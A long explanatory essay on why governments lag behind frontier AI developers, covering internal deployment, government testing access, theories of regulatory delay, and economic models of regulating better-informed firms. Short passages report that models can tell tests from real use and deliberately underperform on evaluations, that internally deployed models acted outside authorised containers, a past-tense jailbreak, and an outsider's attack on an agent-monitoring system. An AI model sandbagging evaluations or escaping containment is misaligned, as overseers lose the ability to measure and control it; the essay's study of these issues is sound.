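# Government lag on frontier AI and the shift of power toward companies

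## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and who holds it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A small number of developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models. Governments pass laws about the models, test some of them, and would have to deal with the consequences if one went badly wrong, but they depend on the developers for much of what they need to know. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not.

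Three claims recur in policy debate about frontier AI: governments fall behind the technology within months, developers' greater knowledge of it weakens regulation, and this lag and knowledge gap shift power toward the developers and the countries that host them. People tend to argue for all three together, but one can be true while another is false.

In September 2026, warnings about AI were easy to find in the American press, and some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until members had passed AI safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* nonetheless describes Congress as stalling. A legislature in that position is lagging, and it is not obvious that more information from the developers would make it act faster.

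Companies can still know more than governments about frontier AI even where lawmakers act fairly quickly. California passed a law in 2025 that covers even the models developers use only in-house. The state receives summaries of the developers' risk assessments, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that it has no independent way to check them.

Power can also shift to companies for reasons that have little to do with government ignorance or delay. A small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. A government could understand all of those models and still find it hard to do without the companies behind them.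 A government also does not need to understand a model to ban it.

### From training run to later discoveries

Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, is a useful example because the company published its changing estimate of the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment, and external deployment, in that order. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

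During training, the developer knows what data went in, what safety problems have come up and how the model performs on internal tests. Much of this information stays inside the company, according to Bengio and colleagues. A university or a ministry cannot find it out by repeating the work, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Even developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge from training, and nobody can yet reliably explain why a model produced a particular output.

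Even the safety documentation for frontier training is unsettled. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI was still working on a framework for what that documentation should contain, so an inspector who visited during Astra's training would probably have found no standard document to request.

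Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may use it to write code, run experiments or help design its successor. In-house versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customer versions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and systems that can launch training runs. Regulators can learn about a released product without its maker's cooperation, through user complaints, published research, news stories and rivals' analysis. None of these sources exists for an internal system, so a regulator cannot independently establish that it exists or what it can do.

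Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does privileged work in the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This wider definition makes sense because a publicly sold model may also do work in the developer's training pipeline that customers don't see, and an official could test the public version thoroughly without learning about that work.

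Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what share of the computing spent on running models inside the company goes to privileged work, whether those models operate unsteered for minutes or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. These requests suggest what outsiders don't know. Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold this information. Computing figures could reveal a research strategy, and news of a big shift toward internal use might push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have developers give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence and publish only summaries.

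Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding details of recent security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he describes the companies' replies in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The members asked Anthropic, among other things, how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told any government body. According to Casar, Anthropic's reply did not address the question, and neither company released the logs the members had requested. Casar is a critic of the companies and has a position to argue, but he published both replies alongside his own letters.

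Pre-deployment testing checks a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the company's own risk framework. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model did reach that level. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Any government would want to know this early. Some officials may have been told privately before the public was, but OpenAI decided when to announce it.

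Government testers can get more access to frontier models than the public if the developer allows it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), do most of this testing. CAISSI is a division of the Commerce Department and was previously called CAISI and the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and the government teams found weaknesses that the companies then fixed. But this access can lapse. In late September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

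Private assessors may see more than either institute. In November, OpenAI announced that it had begun "embedded assessments", in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a secure on-site environment for them and procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, states the standing objection to such arrangements, which is that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors the companies pick. "Entirely" seems too strong, given what the government teams found in those classifiers, but the developers chose to let those teams in, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

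None of these testers, including the developer, can fully trust a test result. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability on evaluations.

Access to information about a model changes most when the model is released. Anyone with an account can then probe it, and the developer usually publishes a system card, a document with test results and some basic facts about how it trained the model. The developer also gains records of how people use the model, which outside researchers seldom get to study.

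People outside the companies often make further discoveries about a model. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got harmful requests past a model's safety training by putting them in the past tense. Other researchers found that language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about the same as before on standard benchmarks. Outsiders can find even more when they have access to a company's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Developers generally know more than outsiders, but a skilled outsider with access can find things they have missed.

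### What models can do now, what is coming, and how soon

Knowing about frontier AI can mean knowing what a model can do now, what developers are building, or how capable models will be in six or twelve months. Governments lack some of these kinds of knowledge more than others.

Governments can assess present capability more easily than the other things they need to know about frontier AI, at least for released models, because a competent institute can buy access and run tests. But the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything on sale, so even careful tests of the best public model understate what the most advanced systems can do.

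Outsiders get only fragments of information about what developers are building. Companies announce data centres, and executives announce goals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A ministry can learn from such goals what a company hopes to do, but it mostly has to guess whether the work is on schedule and which training runs are under way. The company already knows these things, and because they are existing facts rather than forecasts, a law could require their disclosure.

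Nobody knows for certain what AI models will be able to do a year from now. Developers have a head start because they have already used models that the public will get months later. Beyond that, they are extrapolating like everyone else, and they have commercial reasons to make high estimates. This uncertainty is a particular problem for lawmakers because major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so it has to fit models that do not exist when drafting starts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply to models above a certain amount of training computation. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computation when they answer, so training computation may now be the wrong thing to measure. Officials might have chosen the same thresholds even if they had known everything about the models that existed at the time.

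### Which part of government

Besides the two testing institutes, several other public bodies have a stake in frontier AI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Legislatures write the laws and can demand answers from companies, though they may not get them. Consumer agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Security agencies defend government networks and collect intelligence on foreign AI programmes.

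One of these bodies may know what another does not. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to CAISSI to stop publishing its findings on what leading models can do. By August, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At least some of the facts Congress lacked were presumably in the government's own files.

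The administration's voluntary framework for testing frontier models is a similar case. The White House finalised it in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government. The White House's cyber office then still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

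Even control of CAISSI is divided. According to an account relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly with his department. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee was still advancing a bill to put the centre into law. Legislators often start from whatever has become public. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was seeking language on containing models after a security incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face.

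No one can test the claim that "the government did not know" unless it specifies an office and a date. If the developer told nobody, a disclosure law might help. If the developer told one office and that office did not pass the information on, such a law would change nothing, and public bodies would need to change how they share information with each other.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

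Evidence about one of the three claims is often of little use in judging the others. For example, a chart of rapid AI progress supports the claim that governments are lagging, but it doesn't show who benefits.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why delay or a knowledge gap would weaken regulation, and on what assumptions | Whether those assumptions hold for AI |
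| Measurements of speed | How far models improve while a law takes shape | Whether officials were ignorant, or who gained from the delay |
| Disclosure records and laws | What developers publish or must report | How much they hold back, and whether regulators use what they receive |
| Staffing and budgets | Whether a public body could plausibly run its own tests | What its staff actually know, since a small team with good access may know more than a large one without |
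| Experiments and interviews | How new information changes officials' judgements, and what they believe they lack | Whether they would act the same way under political pressure |
| Cases from 2026 | Who knew what, and when, in a real decision | How typical the decision was |
| Comparisons with other industries | Whether regulators elsewhere have coped with better-informed companies | Whether the same methods suit a technology that changes monthly |

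Information asymmetry is also hard to measure because the best evidence for it is hidden. The public cases are only those that a company disclosed, a journalist uncovered or an outsider found by chance, so they are a minimum. When a year passes with no public cases at a developer, outsiders can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody outside found out.

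## Theories of why rules arrive late

The complaint that rules come too late is older than frontier AI. The best-known version comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and that by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes several ways out of it.

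### The Collingridge dilemma

The dilemma has two halves, one about information and one about power. The information half concerns a technology's early years, when closer study doesn't help much because many of the effects don't exist yet. Parson (2016) explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that effects become evident only as people build a technology into products, sell it widely and change their behaviour around it. For example, an engineer testing an early smartphone could not have measured its effect on road safety.

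The power half concerns the later years, when businesses and customers depend on the technology and resist limits on it. To overcome that resistance, a government needs legal authority, competent staff and political support, and it can lack all of these even when it knows exactly what is wrong. A technology that develops slowly can become just as entrenched before anyone notices the damage.

Parson shows that governments have often brought dangerous technologies under control, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never do. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they limited exhaust, but they did eventually control it. Regulators tend to catch up when the harm comes from familiar materials, even if the machine is new. Experts found the accident risks of civilian nuclear power hard to calculate, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them,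 and hardly anyone opposed strict safety controls in principle.

Parson put AI among the harder cases because the term covers many activities with different risks, so a rule aimed at "AI" will tend to catch the wrong ones. Parson made this argument years before today's frontier models, and the picture now looks mixed. Only a handful of developers train these models, which resembles the nuclear case, but the models are used across the whole economy. The dilemma is probably worse for regulating use than for regulating training, although strict control of training has far more opponents than nuclear safety ever did.

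### The pacing problem, step by step

The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. The idea is most associated with the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology was accelerating while the law, if anything, was slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked and courts slow. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none.

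Making a law takes many steps, and each is slow for its own reasons. Somebody in government first has to notice a change. Then enough people have to agree that it matters, which can take years when the kind of harm is new. Parson found that at this stage, honest scientific disagreement gets mixed up with arguments from companies that would lose money.

Next, drafters have to define what the law covers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments could prepare to regulate AI, gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning system. That figure excludes the project's other costs, but the threshold would still have become outdated very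 quickly. Bargaining probably made this worse. Earlier versions had a definition that officials could update more easily, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed sum was added to reassure startups.

The bill then has to pass, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If a statute leaves the details to an agency, the agency starts its own process, which Dickinson (2026) describes in *Law Proofing the Future*. Officials must produce analyses, take public comments and get through executive review, and their lawyers rewrite the draft with future lawsuits in mind. Administrative lawyers call the resulting rigidity "ossification".

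A finished rule still needs people to apply it. Governments struggle to hire AI specialists, partly because private pay can be many times higher. Enforcement then raises questions that only courts can settle. Dickinson gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s. Federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about whether it covered people who misused their legitimate access, and the Supreme Court did not address the statute until 2021.

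Governments can shorten several of these steps:

- Noticing, by requiring developers to report what they find.
- Agreeing, by writing "if-then" rules in advance, which take effect when a specified trigger occurs, such as a model reaching a given capability.
- Drafting, by letting an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition.
- Rulemaking, by allowing the agency to skip the public comment period.
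- Staffing, by hiring before the law exists.

Bargaining is much harder to speed up. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which collected expert opinion on European AI policy, quotes one respondent who blamed slow decisions on the need to consult every group in society. That delay has a purpose, and Winter and Bullock accept that skipping public comment removes a channel for public input. They also accept that recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much authority Congress can hand to agencies.

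Another respondent in the same study disputed that regulation always lags, and pointed to European laws written without reference to a particular technology. Such laws help, but they still have to name what they regulate. The EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office update a good deal, but the statute itself targets models rather than the companies that make them, and it is now often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

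### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report* to help with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave the public exposed. Collingridge worried that if governments waited, the technology would become too hard to change. The evidence dilemma is mostly about harm during the wait, so it applies even to a government that keeps all its power to intervene.

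In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that a yearly edition of the safety report could not keep up, so they began publishing updates in between. Faster publishing helps officials notice developments, but it doesn't help with evidence that takes years to emerge, such as a model's effect on a profession.

The case for acting early depends on whether regulators would do more harm by acting too early or too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for early action because damage can multiply in tightly connected systems, while the burden of extra safeguards often only grows additively. Delay may therefore do orders of magnitude more harm than early intervention. A regulator who waits for complete evidence may get it only after intervention has become less effective.

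Winter and Bullock worry more about early mistakes. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. They add that regulatory regimes are hard to reverse. If so, the damage from a bad early rule can also compound for decades. The complexity argument is therefore a better justification for measures that are easy to withdraw, such as an extra round of testing, than for permanent bans.

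### Lag as a choice

All of these theories assume that governments are trying to regulate and failing to keep up, but some may not be trying. Bengio and colleagues note that governments increasingly treat AI as strategically important, and may hold back on safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries aren't adopting similar ones. Others disagree that new rules are needed. A legislator who believes that AI laws would do more harm than good has decided not to act, which looks the same as delay from outside.

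Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace the American lag to older decisions. They adapt the term "regulatory debt" from "technical debt", programmers' name for shortcuts that make later changes to software harder. Regulatory debt builds up when a government stretches laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones that fit. The United States never dealt with the problems of data brokers, search engines, cloud computing and app stores, all of which AI companies now rely on. A law covering only a few frontier developers would leave those problems in place, so Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency with a much wider remit.

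Slowness only partly explains why rules arrive late, because the American government can evidently move fast against a frontier developer when it wants to and already has a power it can use. In June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls on national security grounds. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. But stopping one release is much easier than writing a general rule, and the episode produced no rule for later cases.

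Regulatory debt explains the American position better than the European one. The EU has passed major technology laws but still has trouble hiring AI experts and deciding what counts as a new model.

### Does existing law already apply?

Dickinson thinks the search for new AI rules is mostly a mistake, because general law already covers most of the harm. Defamation law requires publication and fault, but it has never required a human author. If a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, its developer could therefore be liable for a defective design, or for leaving the falsehood up after learning about it. Product liability works similarly for many accidents. Specific rules also become outdated. Many American states once banned anyone under eighteen from operating elevators faster than 200 feet per minute, or a little over two miles an hour.

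The pacing problem should affect standards less than rules. A speed limit is a rule, so the legislature has to decide in advance how fast is too fast. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, which a court applies after seeing what happened, so nobody has to predict the technology. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, supports part of this argument, observing that AI mostly changes activities that already fall under somebody's jurisdiction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise notes that oversight tends to pass to the courts where formal rules are missing.

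Dickinson concedes that some cases are difficult. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause may lie in the code, the training data or some interaction that no one can reconstruct. Courts could then leave the loss with the victim or make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. With frontier models, Bengio and colleagues point out, it is hard even to trace harm to a design choice when the developer's risk management records aren't public. A lawsuit also needs an injured person who knows whom to sue. Because courts mostly act after the injury, they are poorly suited to dealing with a possible catastrophe, though they can reasonably handle harms such as defamation by a chatbot.

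Dickinson praises old law, while Ramzanali and Lenhart call reliance on it a debt, but their views partly overlap. Dickinson praises broad principles such as negligence and fraud, and he criticises the stretching of the anti-hacking statute much as Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise the use of export controls. They still disagree about whether broad principles are enough.

### Prepare now, regulate later

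Winter and Bullock propose to solve the timing problem by separating preparation from regulation, an approach they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy rules for now and build the capacity to act competently later, so they would not have to guess how AI will develop. The argument rests on four assumptions: that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years.

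In practice this means confidential reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, better-funded testing bodies, tighter security at developers and much more hiring. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit. Collingridge had proposed something similar. According to Genus and Stirling, his remedies included keeping options open, making decisions easy to correct and managing entrenchment.

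The newer version seems weak on entrenchment. Reports and expert staff help with the information half of the dilemma but do little about the power half, because companies and public services can keep growing more dependent on the models while officials prepare. A government might end up well informed about a technology it no longer dares to restrict. It could also leave its new authority unused for simpler reasons, such as a change of administration or fear of slowing the economy.

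Winter and Bullock spend more time on the opposite danger, that officials will use new powers too eagerly or against political enemies. They leave wider emergency powers off their list for that reason, and ask for close oversight by elected bodies.

Preparation may also come too late. Its advocates accept that it will no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they set no date or threshold for that point. Much of their programme also needs legislation, which has to get through a Congress that passed 27 laws in a year. By their own account, bills to set up federal testing have had no serious chance of passing.

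### Telling slowness, ignorance and unwillingness apart

A government is slow if it knows about a problem and is working on it but hasn't finished. It is ignorant if it lacks facts that would have led it to act, and unwilling if it has the facts and the means but chooses not to act. Slowness calls for faster procedures, ignorance for disclosure, and unwillingness for political pressure or persuasion.

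Dates help to separate these theories. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots run by general-purpose AI, proposes measuring reporting latency and institutional response time separately. Applying the same measures to frontier models could show where the delay occurs. A long gap between an event and the day officials learn of it suggests ignorance, while a long gap between that day and their response suggests either slowness or unwillingness. Further observations are needed to tell those two apart.

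| What to observe | If the cause is slowness | If the cause is ignorance | If the cause is unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials receive new facts about a danger | Work starts but takes a long time | Action follows fairly soon | Little changes |
| Officials already hold a suitable power | They use it while a new law is pending | They use it once they learn of the danger | They leave it alone |
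| A bill is before the legislature | It moves, step by step | Members keep asking for basic facts | Leaders never schedule a vote |
| Someone offers cheap, useful information | They accept it | They accept it | They decline it or let it lapse |

By these tests, ignorance is a weak explanation for the lack of a federal law on frontier AI. California and New York passed transparency laws for frontier developers, and they seem to have had no information that Congress lacked.

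One cause of delay can produce another, as when a government lacks information because it chose not to collect it. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but accepted the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, a statute on defence production, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

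Interested parties can also manufacture ignorance. Parson's example is climate change, where opponents of controls kept up an appearance of scientific controversy even though scientists had understood the basic mechanism for more than a century. An official who cites uncertainty about AI may be sincere or may be looking for a reason to wait. One way to find out is to ask the official what evidence would be enough to justify a rule, record the answer, and see whether the official acts when that evidence arrives.

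## Theories of regulating a company that knows more

Even a government that is quick and willing to act relies on the developer for many of the facts it needs to make decisions about frontier models. Economists have studied regulators in this position since the early 1980s, mostly those overseeing electricity and telephone monopolies. Their models concern prices and costs, but much of the reasoning also applies to safety.

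### Hidden information and hidden action

Hidden information is a fact about a company that the regulator does not know when it makes a rule, such as how much it costs a power company to generate electricity. Economists call that fact the company's "type". Hidden action is something the company does that the regulator cannot observe, such as how hard its managers work to cut costs.

Frontier AI involves both hidden information, such as a developer's private test results for a finished model, and hidden action, such as the care the developer puts into further testing. A rule that forces the developer to hand over its test scores does little to make it run better tests.

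Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best a regulator can do when only the monopolist knows its costs. The regulator asks the company what its costs are, then sets its price and subsidy according to the answer. The rule must ensure that the company does not make a loss and cannot gain by lying.

Suppose a company's cost per unit is either $6 or $10. If the regulator pays whatever cost the company reports, a $6 company will report $10 and keep $4 on every unit. If a company that reports $10 may sell 100 units, lying earns the $6 company $400, so the regulator has to let it earn at least $400 in profit for it to report truthfully. The regulator could let companies that report $10 sell only 70 units, which cuts the necessary profit to $280. But if the company's cost really is $10, its customers go without 30 units that were worth producing.

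A regulator that knows less than the company must either leave the company a gain or accept a worse rule, and the best policy usually involves some of each. Economists call the gain an "information rent" because the company earns it purely by knowing something the regulator doesn't. The rent matters less to a regulator that cares as much about shareholders as about customers and can raise money for subsidies without doing damage elsewhere, but few governments are in that position.

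The revelation principle justifies building a theory of regulation around asking companies for the truth. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), one of the works that apply this theory to AI, explains the principle with the regulator as the designer of a scheme and model providers as the parties with private information. If any scheme, however elaborate, can produce the outcome the regulator wants, so can one that simply asks each provider to report its private information and makes honesty the provider's best choice.

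Baron and Myerson assume that the regulator can pay the company, which real regulators often can't do. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) rule out such payments and find conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap. Their proof is about prices, but it is a reason not to dismiss a uniform limit on AI models just because it ignores differences between developers.

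A regulator has more trouble getting honest information from a company it will regulate again. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), written when the French economist won the Nobel prize, describes a "ratchet effect" that Tirole studied with Jean-Jacques Laffont. A company that reveals low costs this year can expect tighter terms next year, so it hides them. Laffont and Tirole proved that a regulator that cannot commit to future terms will never get companies at every cost level to reveal their true costs at the start. An AI developer might hesitate to report that a safeguard was cheap to build, or that a model nearly escaped its controls, if it expects stricter rules for its next model. Promising leniency for honest reports would help only if developers believed the promise would survive a change of government.

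A regulator can also learn by comparing similar companies, which economists call benchmarking. If one developer says a safeguard is too expensive but two rivals already use it, officials have reason to doubt the claim even without seeing anyone's accounts. Comparison doesn't reveal a danger that all the developers have missed.

### What the missing information is worth

Suppose a regulator can either let a developer release a model or delay the release until the developer has fixed it. The numbers below are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

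| | Low-risk model | High-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm if released | 10 | 200 |
| Cost to society of a delay, which removes the harm | 60 | 60 |

A regulator that cannot tell the two kinds of model apart has to treat them the same way. Its average loss per model is 60 if it delays them all and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 48 if it releases them all, so it releases them. An informed regulator delays only the high-risk models, and its average loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. The information is therefore worth 28 per model, which is the most the regulator should spend on a perfect test.

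All of that value comes from the one model in five that the regulator would treat differently. If the regulator could not delay anything, it would lose 48 whether or not it knew which models were dangerous.

The regulator could ask the developer. But a delay costs the developer 40, so a developer with a high-risk model saves 40 by reporting that the risk is low. If the regulator catches a false report with probability 0.1, the expected penalty for lying is a tenth of the fine. Honesty pays only if the fine is at least 400, which is ten times what the developer gains from the lie and twice the harm that the model would be expected to do. (If a developer caught lying also has to accept the delay, 360 is enough.)

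Better detection reduces the fine needed. If the regulator catches half of all false reports, a fine of 80 is enough. Statutes often cap fines, and if the cap is 100, the regulator has to catch at least 40 percent of false reports.

It also helps to audit the reports that companies would gain from falsifying. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), the regulator audits companies that report high costs, because reporting high costs lets them charge a higher price, and orders a refund if the costs turn out to be lower. An AI developer benefits from reporting that its model is low risk, so regulators should audit those reports. There is little point in spending the same effort on a developer that admits its model is dangerous.

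Baron and Myerson's original regulator cannot check reports, so it cannot fine anyone for a false one. In this example, it could instead pay a developer 40 for admitting that a model is high-risk. An informed regulator would have ordered the delay and let the developer bear the cost, so the 40 is an information rent. If the government refuses to pay, it again allows every release and loses 48. Paying might still be unwise because of an effect the example leaves out: it would shield developers from some of the cost of building dangerous models.

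So far, the developer has known which kind of model it has. Suppose instead that it has to test the model to find out, that testing is optional, and that the fine applies only to deliberate lies. A developer that tests and reports honestly has a 20 percent chance of a delay costing 40, so it expects to lose 8. A developer that never tests can truthfully say that it knows of no serious risk, and it loses nothing. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe the same problem with medicines, where a drug company that must disclose all its findings may run fewer studies of side effects. A disclosure law for AI therefore needs to specify some of the tests a developer must run, as well as what it must report.

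### When silence gives a company away

Fines may be unnecessary if companies have their own reasons to disclose. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that they do, because an intelligent audience will take silence as bad news.

In a simple example, four developers have models with risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, where lower is safer. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, the audience assumes the average, 25, for each. The developer with a score of 10 looks worse than it is, so it publishes. The average for the rest is now 30, so the developer with 20 publishes as well, and then the one with 30. The last developer can stay silent, but everyone now knows its score. Economists call this "unraveling". If it worked reliably, mandatory disclosure would be unnecessary.

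Voluntary disclosure fails to reveal every developer's risk if publishing does too much harm to the developer. Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as an 8-point rise in its perceived risk would. The two safest developers still publish. If the other two, with risk scores of 30 and 40, stay silent, outsiders assign each the average score of 35. Publishing would lower the perceived risk of the developer with a score of 30 by only 5 points, so it stays silent, and outsiders can't tell it from the developer with a score of 40. For a frontier developer, publishing could reveal research methods to competitors or weaknesses to hackers.

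Unraveling also fails when the audience can't tell whether a company has the information. A developer that says nothing about biological weapons may have had an alarming result or may never have run the test. This makes silence only weak evidence of an alarming result, so a developer that has one can withhold it without drawing much suspicion. The problem seems especially likely with frontier AI, where developers choose many of their own tests. If they had to publish a list of the tests they ran, even without the results, silence about a listed test would be stronger evidence of a bad result.

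Voluntary disclosure also depends on someone penalizing companies that stay silent. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants generally did not disclose their hygiene reports until a law forced them to, and that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average. The regulator in the worked example doesn't penalize silence either. It releases the models of silent developers, so a developer with a low-risk model gains nothing by proving that the risk is low.

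The regulator could change this by announcing that it will delay any model whose developer does not prove that the risk is low. If proof is free and reliable, all developers with low-risk models will provide it, the regulator will delay only the high-risk models, and the average loss will fall to 20 without any fines. Some low-risk models would probably lack proof, and delaying each of them would add a loss of 50. The policy would still do better than releasing every model unless more than about 70 percent of low-risk models lacked proof. It is unclear whether anyone can prove that a frontier model is safe, or whether a government would delay a popular product for lack of proof.

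The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a company unsure what its audience wants may be safest saying nothing. A company may also have several audiences, and a model's skill at hacking might attract security firms but alarm officials. Disclosure can also damage a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

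Developers volunteer some unwelcome facts. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, though customers also learned from that warning how powerful the model was. Publishing such a result is weak evidence that a developer would also publish findings that its safeguards had failed.

Mandatory disclosure is not automatically an improvement, however. If companies stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose can leave society worse off. They may also improve what they have to report and neglect the rest. Dranove and Jin's example is hospital report cards, which may have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. By contrast, *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how information about AI systems affects people's reliance on them, recommends enforceable minimum disclosure even if it is incomplete. People choosing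 a product can act on partial information by going elsewhere, but a regulator with only advisory powers does not have that option.

Independent certifiers could check what companies publish, but they have interests too. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Even honest ratings can mislead if a company collects several and publishes the best. American garages that test car exhausts have a similar incentive to pass failing cars, because leniency attracts customers, and many local authorities send anonymous testers to catch those that do. Safety assessors chosen by an AI developer have the same incentive to be lenient, so someone other than the developer needs to check them.

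### Capture by interest, dependence and outlook

The theories so far assume an honest regulator who lacks facts. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers its regulator toward the industry's interests and away from the public's. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, defines it in much the same way and complains that people use the idea far too loosely. A decision that pleases a developer does not by itself show capture, because the decision may also be right.

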